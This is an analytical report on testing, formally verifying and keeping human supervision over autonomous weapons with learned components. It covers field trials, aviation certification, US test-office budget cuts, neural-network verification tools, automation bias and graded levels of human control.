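Field trials can help to measure the gap between the simulator and reality. Engineers can recreate each real flight in the simulator and compare the position errors, identification scores and delays, so even flights without a failure provide useful data. They can also count the flights on which the system met something the simulator did not represent. The 3/n rule applies to these surprises too, so engineers need about 300 independent flights without one to support the claim that they occur on fewer than 1 per cent of missions. Those flights no longer support the claim once the enemy does something new.

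Simulation therefore adds the most evidence when the physical model is accurate and the conditions are known, as when testing how much distance a weapon needs to turn at a virtual fence. It is least useful for predicting whether an identifier will recognise a radar that an enemy has tried to disguise.

### The aviation approach

Civil aviation cannot rely on testing alone either. For large airliners, regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers developed the software. For ordinary code, engineers trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that check it. They cannot do this for a learned component, because its individual parameters do not correspond to requirements.

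The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance, set out most fully in a concept paper of March 2024. Developers define the operating envelope and derive data requirements from it. They show that the data are complete and representative, train the model, and test it on data not used in training. They then check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the trained model, and an independent party verifies the process. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory text on trustworthy AI.

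SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its planned first edition covers models that developers freeze before approval, not models that learn in flight. In November 2026 Grosvenor and colleagues described the standard as still in development. They also cite newer EASA guidance from 2026, but note that the papers, roadmaps and draft standards do not form a single certification regime. The aviation documents they describe call for an independent monitor, hard limits and a human on the loop.

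Much of this would also apply to weapons, since none of these steps depends on the aircraft's purpose. A ministry could require a written operating envelope, a traceable record of the training data, an independent test set and a comparison between the trained model and its compressed version. These steps would expose basic errors, such as test data leaking into the training set or a season missing from the data.

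The requirement for representative data is much harder to transfer from civil aviation to weapons. Enemy radar crews will change the appearance of their equipment to avoid detection, a problem that does not arise with runways. Civil aviation also has millions of routine flights to learn from and a strong practice of sharing incident reports, whereas armed forces fight rarely and keep their failures secret. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft that a company wants to sell, but a defence ministry often buys, tests and approves the same weapon. It therefore needs some way to protect its testers from pressure from the people who want the weapon in service.

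### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, that protection comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983. The armed services run most of the trials, while the office oversees them and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In his order, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he said that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons.

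*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reports that the Pentagon testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth opposing the cuts, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO but gives 126 posts before the cut. The testing office reduced the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, but its workload still rose from about three programmes per post to nearly four, based on the figures in GAO's table.

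GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The staff also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. GAO was concerned that the services might be using a fast purchasing route, the "middle tier", to avoid operational testing. That route would suit a weapon whose learned software changes quickly, and in February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on it.

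Congress initially resisted the cuts. For 2026 it provided $336 million for the account that funds the office and related test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ArcaMax. It also passed a law requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the Department of War requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds, according to its April budget tables, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

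In June the House Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft bill with $127.4 million for the account, $15 million above the request but still 62 per cent below the 2026 figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's own use on 15 November, so Congress had not yet settled the amount. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a different Senate committee proposed giving the office a new duty to ensure that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries".

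The cuts reduce the number of independent people who can ask whether 300 successful trials came from 300 sites or 30. Outsiders also find it harder to ask. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed all its public reports from its website. The services can still run good trials, and there is no public evidence that the cuts have let a particular faulty autonomous weapon through.

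## What mathematical proof can show

Trials can set an upper bound on how often a weapon fails in conditions like those of the test, but they cannot rule out a failure that nobody tried to produce. Formal verification can sometimes rule out such a failure by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. If the radar hunter's engagement gate contains the rule "refuse if the time is past the limit", an engineer can prove from the code that the gate will never allow an attack after the limit, whatever the position and score.

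A learning component contains no such rule, but once its parameters are frozen, it is a fixed mathematical function, so a tool can calculate what it will and won't do over a range of inputs.

### The robustness property

Most proofs about image classifiers concern robustness, which means that no small change to a particular picture alters its label. The standard statement is:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: s_c(x′) > s_j(x′) for all j ≠ c

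| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The original picture, as a list of numbers |
| x′ | An altered version of the picture |
| xᵢ, x′ᵢ | The i-th number in each list, such as the brightness of one pixel |
| ε (epsilon) | The most that any one number may change |
| c | The label that the classifier gives the original picture |
| s_j(x′) | The classifier's score for class j on the altered picture |

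A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and an ε of 1/255 lets each one move by one step on the usual brightness scale. If each can go up, go down or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of the picture. Nobody could test them all, but one proof covers them, including any that an attacker might design.

### A proof for a tiny network

Suppose an identifier has only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

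h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

Units that replace negative values with zero, as these do, are called ReLUs and are very common. The network's score for "radar" is h₁, and its score for "other" is h₂ + 0.2. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 1.6 for "radar" and 1.0 for "other", so the label is "radar".

The simplest way to prove robustness is with interval bounds. The tool replaces each input with its permitted range and calculates the lowest and highest values each score could reach. If the lowest "radar" score is above the highest "other" score, the label cannot change.

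| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Range of x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Score for "radar" | 1.45 to 1.75 | 1.15 to 2.05 |
| Score for "other" | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| Lowest "radar" minus highest "other" | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Result | Proved | Unknown |

The method can return "unknown" even when the label cannot change. At ε = 0.15, the lowest "radar" score requires x₁ to be 0.45 and the highest "other" score requires it to be 0.75, so no single picture can produce both. The method misses this because it keeps only the range of each value, not how the values depend on each other.

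The tool can still prove that the label stays "radar" throughout the range if it cuts the range of x₁ into three equal slices and repeats the calculation for each. In every slice, the lowest "radar" score is 0.10 above the highest "other" score. The tool could also keep track of the formulas. Both hidden units stay positive throughout the range, so the difference between the scores simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.2, which is never less than 0.30.

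At ε = 0.35 the property is false, because the input (0.6, 0.05) is within the permitted distance but scores 1.25 for "radar" and 1.35 for "other". Such an input is called a counterexample, and a tool that finds one disproves the property.

### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tracks formulas through the network and splits the problem where necessary. It settled 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and then calculated bounds without splitting produced only 544 proofs.

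These totals measure how well the tools perform, not how safe the networks are, because the people who set the problems often left out the easy ones. The results for particular networks are more informative.

| Network | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions | Ten rules about the advice | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems |
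| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to some or all of the picture's 150,528 numbers | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
| A cut-down version of the YOLO object detector | At least one detection of the object survives small changes | 66 proofs in 72 problems |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 problems |
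| Three traffic-sign classifiers | The label survives small changes | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 problems |

Proofs are therefore possible for quite large networks, but the sets of inputs they cover can be very small. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. At 50 metres a second, the radar hunter travels a hundredth of a millimetre in a fifth of a microsecond.

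Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers scored over 95 per cent on ordinary test pictures of German signs, so high accuracy did not make them robust. However, the verification problems for these classifiers used only nine photographs and an unusual type of network that stores most of its parameters as +1 or −1.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With an ε of 2/255, one network labelled 84 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 66 per cent. With an ε of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, the figures for the same design fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent correctly, so a weapon's buyer might reasonably prefer one of those,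 even without the proof.

The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They want every tool to eventually produce a proof that separate software can check.

### Computing time

Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once a tool has determined which of these each unit does, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 undetermined units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Good tools rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, though not always enough. α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six modest image classifiers, ran out of time on about 5 per cent of them overall and on 14 per cent for the worst network.

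Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. In verification, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP.

The proof works by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article from a Chinese science newspaper, describes the puzzle as a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of them must be in its named position. For the rule "A on, B on or C off", a ReLU can calculate:

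max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

Here 1 means on and 0 means off. The result is 1 if all three switches are in the wrong position and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the results of one such unit per rule, and use further units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The total is then zero only if the switches satisfy every rule, so a tool that could always decide quickly whether any input exists that gives zero could solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

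This does not prove that exact verification must take exponential time, because whether NP-complete problems have a fast solution is still an open question, known as P versus NP. Many computer scientists had gone further than assuming that no fast solution exists. They had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with a new algorithm. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of switches. This grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of n.

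The discovery doesn't make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which is far too many for any computer to store. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and many others are manageable. In the competition, four of the tools settled all 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 switches.

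### Writing down the property

A proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved, which a faster computer would not supply. The radar hunter's buyers want its identifier never to label a civilian vehicle as a radar. To prove this, a tool would need a formula for the set of all pictures that show a civilian vehicle, and nobody can write one. A definition such as "has wheels and a cab but no antenna" would not solve the problem, because the tool would then need formulas for wheels, cabs and antennas. A lorry's legal status can also depend on what it is carrying, which may not be visible.

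ACAS Xu is much easier to specify because its five inputs describe the position and movement of two aircraft. Engineers can write a rule entirely in ranges of numbers, such as one that says the network must advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

Robustness is a fairly poor substitute for the property that buyers want. A cloud's shadow can change thousands of pixels by far more than 8/255, although a person still sees the same vehicle. Proofs for 10,000 photographs cover only those photographs and versions of them with small pixel changes. They also do not show that the labels are right. If the identifier labels a water tower as a radar, a tool may be able to prove that the identifier will make the same mistake on every similar picture.

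Some researchers describe the set of pictures with a second network. In one group of competition problems, a generator network slants a picture of a handwritten digit, and the property to prove is that the classifier reads the digit correctly at every slant within a set range. The winner settled all 72 problems and proved the property in 64 of them. In another group, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, based on the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verification tool then works with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

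Developers could try the same with snow or camouflage netting. But the proof would cover only the snow or netting that the generator can produce, and developers would need tests to find out how closely that resembles the real thing.

### Conditions the proof assumes

Even when a property is perfectly specified, its proof depends on assumptions about the world. For example, a proof that the gate refuses every attack outside the search area relies on the position that the gate receives. If false satellite signals make that position wrong, the gate could allow an attack outside the area without contradicting the proof.

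A proof also depends on assumptions about the computer that runs the model. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software version and processor type used to check counterexamples, because a borderline counterexample could be valid on one machine but not on another. A proof about the model on a developer's computer therefore does not automatically apply to a compressed version on the munition's chip.

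Verifying a whole machine requires more assumptions, because the proof has to use a simplified model of it. Baras and colleagues therefore consider a robot design assured only after it has passed mathematical verification, simulation trials and checks by runtime monitors.

### Proving the code around the learning component

Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating formal proof on components and interfaces whose correct behaviour people can specify. The radar hunter's gate is a good candidate because it is short and most of its inputs are quantities such as position and time. Its property might be that it permits an attack only if all of these are true:

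- the reported position of the target is at least 50 metres inside the search area
- at least 12 seconds remain before the time limit
- the weapon has attacks left
- the identifier's score is above 0.9

The proof can allow the score to be any number. It then holds however the identifier behaves, even after retraining, but it does not show that the object is a radar.

A gate that refused every attack would also satisfy this property. Gopinath therefore argues that a specification needs two parts, what a system is allowed to do and what it must be able to do. The second part would require the gate to permit an attack when all the conditions are met.

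Engineers can also prove properties of interfaces, for example that the gate rejects every message with a missing field or an out-of-date picture. They can use a proof checker to confirm that the modules' contracts fit together. In the earlier jamming example, a proof checker would not have accepted the argument until someone listed satellite signals as an assumption.

#### CopilotVerifier

Monitors are also suitable for proof, and NASA has flown some whose code engineers had formally verified. The engineers wrote them in Copilot, a language for describing rules about streams of sensor readings, which a program then translates into C code for the aircraft. A mistake in the translation could turn a correct rule into a faulty monitor. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe CopilotVerifier, a tool that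 checks each translation by proving three things:

1. The rules and the C program start in matching states.
2. From matching states, the same input always leads to matching states.
3. In matching states, both raise the same alarms with the same values.

Together these cover a run of any length, because each step begins where the previous one ended. The tool also proves that the C program cannot crash, or crashes only where the original rules would. For a simple thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, it divides the work into 49 small statements for an automatic solver to check. Thirty of them confirm that the program never reads outside its allotted memory.

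CopilotVerifier found several real bugs in Copilot. In one, the rules gave the sign of zero as 0, but the C program gave it as 1. NASA's Langley Research Center has since used the tool on drone monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. CopilotVerifier also verified a monitor that detects when an uncrewed aircraft is too close to another. The solver proved the main statement in less than a second.

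The project took just under a year, whereas fully verified compilers have taken teams several years. Scott and colleagues saved time by accepting some gaps. They assumed the C compiler was correct, and their tool checks an unoptimised version of the program even if the aircraft will run an optimised one. By default, the tool checks decimal arithmetic only by confirming that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. For the Langley drones, the engineers added randomised tests of memory use, timing and crashes.

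Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which shows that the code follows the rules, from validation, which shows that the rules are the right ones. If an engineer types 30 metres instead of 300 as the distance at which the radar hunter must turn back, CopilotVerifier will prove that the code uses 30 metres but will not detect the mistake.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026, AI systems made long machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that an internal Claude model discovered. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI also used Lean to check its own refutation. 许 reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, called OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. People had to rewrite the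 argument to understand it, but Lean could check it without a rewrite.

A weapons developer could use AI in the same way to write a long proof about the gate's code. Engineers would not have to follow every line if a trusted checker accepted the proof, and they could repeat the process after each update. AI can also help to build verification tools. Two developers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded wrong answers.

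This progress mainly helps with the first limit, computation, and with the human labour that proofs require. Exact verification is still NP-complete, but better tools can settle more of the cases that matter, and proofs about ordinary code need fewer specialists.

AI helps much less with specification. It can draft a property, but somebody still has to check that the property expresses what people intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time. The gate's property is short enough for a commander or a lawyer to check in a similar way, but there is no equivalent statement for "civilian vehicle".

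When proofs take less work to produce, buyers can reasonably demand a machine-checked proof of every gate and monitor, with a list of its assumptions. Easier proofs do not make the assumptions about the environment true, but the list lets planners check before each mission which assumptions an enemy could break.

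## Human supervision of a weapon in operation

A proof about the radar hunter's gate holds only while its assumptions are true, and during a flight a person may be the first to notice that one has failed. In this role, which engineers call supervisory control, the person sets the goals, watches the machine and steps in only when necessary. A supervisor can react to events that no designer thought of, but only with enough information and time. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions involving AI.

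### Four points of control

People can control the radar hunter by choosing its mission and limits, approving a target, vetoing an attack, or aborting one that has begun. Each kind of control depends on situational awareness, time, a working link and the authority to act.

| Control | What the person has to know | Time | Radio link | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mission and its limits | What is in the area, what may enter it during the flight, and how the weapon performs in such conditions | Usually hours | None after launch | To shrink or refuse the mission |
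| Approving a target | What the object is and who is near it | Until the fuel runs low or the target moves | Both ways, until the approval arrives | To say no |
| Watching and vetoing | The same, and that an attack is about to start | Until the attack starts | Both ways, throughout the search | To overrule the weapon without asking a superior |
| Aborting | That something is wrong, and where the munition can safely go instead | Seconds | Both ways, until the munition can no longer turn away | To stop an attack that a superior may have ordered |

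If any of these is missing, the operator does not have control in practice. An operator who understands the situation and has a reliable link to the weapon still cannot stop an attack in time if the rules require a call to headquarters first.

Awareness is the hardest condition to check, because people who lack it may not realise. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. He authorised his men to fire because radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. He still opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the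 open ocean. His experience supports keeping a person responsible, since he told his commander at once that the decision was his, but it also shows that a person with full authority and several sources of information can be wrong.

### The time budget

Suppose the radar hunter identifies an object 1,000 metres away and flies straight towards it at 50 metres a second. It will hit the object in 20 seconds. Sending the picture and the operator's command over the radio link takes 2 seconds in total, and the munition needs 3 seconds to turn away. That leaves 15 seconds for a person to notice the alert, study the picture and decide. If one person supervises five munitions that begin an attack at the same moment, they have 3 seconds for each decision.

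In general, the time for each decision is:

(D ÷ v − link delay − abort time) ÷ n

Here D is the distance at which the weapon identifies the object, v is its speed, and n is the number of simultaneous engagements.

| Situation | Time for each decision |
|---|---|
| One engagement | 15 seconds |
| Five engagements | 3 seconds |
| Five engagements at 80 metres a second | 1.5 seconds |
| Five engagements with a link delay of 7 seconds | 2 seconds |
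| Five engagements, with objects identified at 2,750 metres | 10 seconds |

Earlier identification gives the operator more time, but the image is much less useful. A radar that spans 60 pixels at 1,000 metres spans only about 22 at 2,750, where the operator has 10 seconds to study it. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the operator switches between five screens instantly and never looks at one twice.

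More supervisors would help. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, cites a rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke: one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. By that rule, five munitions with one payload each would need 11 people, and a swarm of 100 would need 201. Few armed forces would buy a swarm that needed so many people, since much of the appeal of swarms is that they need few operators.

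Designers can also choose what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond in time. If it waits for approval, a slow operator only wastes fuel or misses a target, but if it attacks unless somebody objects, a slow operator allows an unchecked attack. A loitering munition can usually wait, but a ship's defensive gun can't, so the crew has to exercise most of their control before switching the gun on.

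### Attention and automation bias

Having plenty of time to intervene does not help an operator who is not paying attention. Boulanin and colleagues describe people as poor supervisors of autonomous machines by default, because human attention wanders. The more reliable a system seems, the less closely people watch it, particularly if they have other work. When something goes wrong, they have to work out what is happening before they can act. After the Patriot shootings of 2003, the commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

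Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alarm has sounded. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

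Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point each classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, at least twice as long as the operator of five munitions would get. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

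The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

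Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably far too high. They count 516 such rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). Many of these "rejections" were therefore probably rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

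The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training reduces automation bias. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for the public, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also not experienced operators at the end of a long shift.

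*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports more worrying results. Participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, and a robot then commented on their choice. The robot disagreed at random, but participants still reversed their identifications. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. These participants had to judge under uncertainty, whereas Kahn's could check the advice in the easier rounds. An operator with a blurred picture and a score of 0.97 is more like Holbrook's participants.

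Automation bias can have a large effect on a mission. Near the town in the earlier example, only 32 per cent of the identifier's alerts were correct. Suppose an operator approves 95 per cent of the real radars and rejects 80 per cent of the false alarms. About 69 per cent of the approved attacks would be on real radars. If automation bias leads the operator to reject only 20 per cent of the false alarms, that figure falls to 36 per cent, only slightly above the 32 per cent expected with no operator.

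### Interfaces and explanations

A good interface can make it easier for operators to question the machine's output. Boulanin and colleagues recommend displays that suit the operator's surroundings and experience, leave them free to concentrate on their main task, and indicate how accurate the information is likely to be. Indicating accuracy is risky with a learned identifier, because its scores may stay high when clouds or camouflage make it unreliable. A display could instead show how the identifier performed in tests under similar conditions, or state that no such tests have been done.

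Participants in Kahn's experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice. If a weapon's display shows the score first, the operator never forms an independent opinion, so the bias could be stronger than in that experiment. Asking the operator to classify the picture before revealing the score would avoid this, but the operator of five munitions does not have time for that.

Many developers hope that explanations will help people predict what a learned system will do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 participants in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained software players of the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* to each pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, or dying quickly. Participants saw a game position with an explanation of the player's behaviour and had to identify the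 player's goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the player did in a similar position during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the player expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the player's next action | 28.7% |
| Picture that highlights what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The reward chart helped mostly with the player that was trying to die, because only that player's rewards were negative. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, and people were often much too confident. The supervisor of a radar hunter faces a similar task if its navigator has learned to fly too high. A smooth flight and a plausible explanation might persuade the supervisor that the aircraft was searching properly, and asking the supervisor whether they understood the explanation would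 not reveal the mistake.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They approximated a software agent's behaviour with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, and had a language model put the relevant branch into words. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately, and found the explanations about as helpful as a human expert's. However, the agents moved around simple grid worlds, where a rule such as "clear the rubble if there is any in the room" covers much of what matters. A photograph of a vehicle under netting can't be described by a similarly short list of facts. Laypeople also struggled to spot facts that a language model had invented.

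Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion. Among people with experience of AI who read text explanations, 51.1 per cent of those who had been wrong switched to a correct suggestion, and 36.9 per cent of those who had been right switched to an incorrect one, so these explanations seem to have helped a little. In another group the figures were 76.7 and 73.3 per cent, so people switched almost as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

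Armed forces should therefore measure whether an interface improves operators' predictions, rather than ask whether they like it. An operator who cannot predict the system's errors has little basis for deciding when to intervene. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a suitable method. Participants are asked to guess how a language model will answer a question, even if they think its answer is wrong, first without an explanation and then with one. Trainers could similarly show operators 100 pictures, some unlike anything in the training data, and ask which ones the identifier will label as radars.

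### How much the operator adds

A person can approve every attack and still have almost no influence on what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object and Z the final outcome, attack or no attack. The human share of responsibility is:

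Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

It is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if two outcomes are equally likely. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. The human share is 0 if the classification determines the outcome and 1 if the classification gives no information about it.

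Suppose the radar hunter's identifier examines 100 objects and flags 20 as radars. An operator can veto any of the 20 attacks but cannot order an attack on the other 80.

| Vetoes | Attacks | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty left after the classification | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.722 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 18 | 0.680 | 0.094 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.469 | 0.200 | 43% |

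In the middle row, the operator vetoes a tenth of the flagged objects. The uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 for a flagged object and zero for any other. A fifth of the objects are flagged, so the average is 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.094, which is 14 per cent of the 0.680 for all objects.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simulated weapon and a perfectly rational operator who makes the final decision. They varied how well the machine and the operator could each tell targets from other objects. Because a rational operator defers to a much better machine, the human share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator on their scale, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and may leave operators legally liable for outcomes they hardly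 influenced.

The share rose again when the operator and the designers valued outcomes differently. If their thresholds for attacking differed by a factor of more than ten, the share reached 40 to 50 per cent even with a machine three times as good. An operator who cares much more about avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did has a reason to overrule an accurate machine.

ResQu measures how much influence an operator has, not whether that influence is good. In the example, an operator who vetoes the only two mistaken attacks scores 14 per cent, the same as one who vetoes two attacks on real radars. An operator who vetoes ten attacks at random scores 43 per cent. A minimum score would be a poor legal requirement, because operators could meet it by interfering more. A score near zero is more informative, because it suggests that human approval may be a formality.

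The model also leaves out time and assumes conditions stay the same. Douer and Meyer find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share, because both have the same information and the final say. This is true only if the operator decides in time. If each engagement allows 3 seconds, an operator who takes longer prevents the attack when in the loop but permits it when on the loop.

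### Graded human roles

Scholars disagree about what makes human control "meaningful". The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start with three roles for the person, who should catch errors that could lead to unlawful attacks, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They argue that no single level of human involvement fulfils these roles for every weapon, and adapt a scale of levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column below adds the effect of losing the radio link at each level.

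| Level | Who does what | If the link fails before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | No attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | No attack |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | The attack goes ahead unless the gate requires a live link |
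| 5 | Software selects and attacks within the goals set before launch | No change |

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions based on the target, the surroundings and the weapon's design. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, and level 3 for attacks in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. They would generally rule out level 5, unless limits on place and time were so tight that people could still trace each targeting decision to the operator. Loitering, learning and swarming are all reasons for more human control, so a person would normally need to choose each target for the radar hunter.

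The main objection is that this makes the weapon depend on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. At level 2, a jammed radar hunter can only circle or go home, so an enemy could protect its radars by jamming the link. The objection is weaker for the final approach. With Ukraine's learned trackers, for example, the pilot has already chosen the target when jamming cuts the link. The scheme therefore allows a weapon to guide itself to a chosen target despite jamming, but not to search for one. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming will regard that as a serious drawback, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the burden on them to justify an exception.

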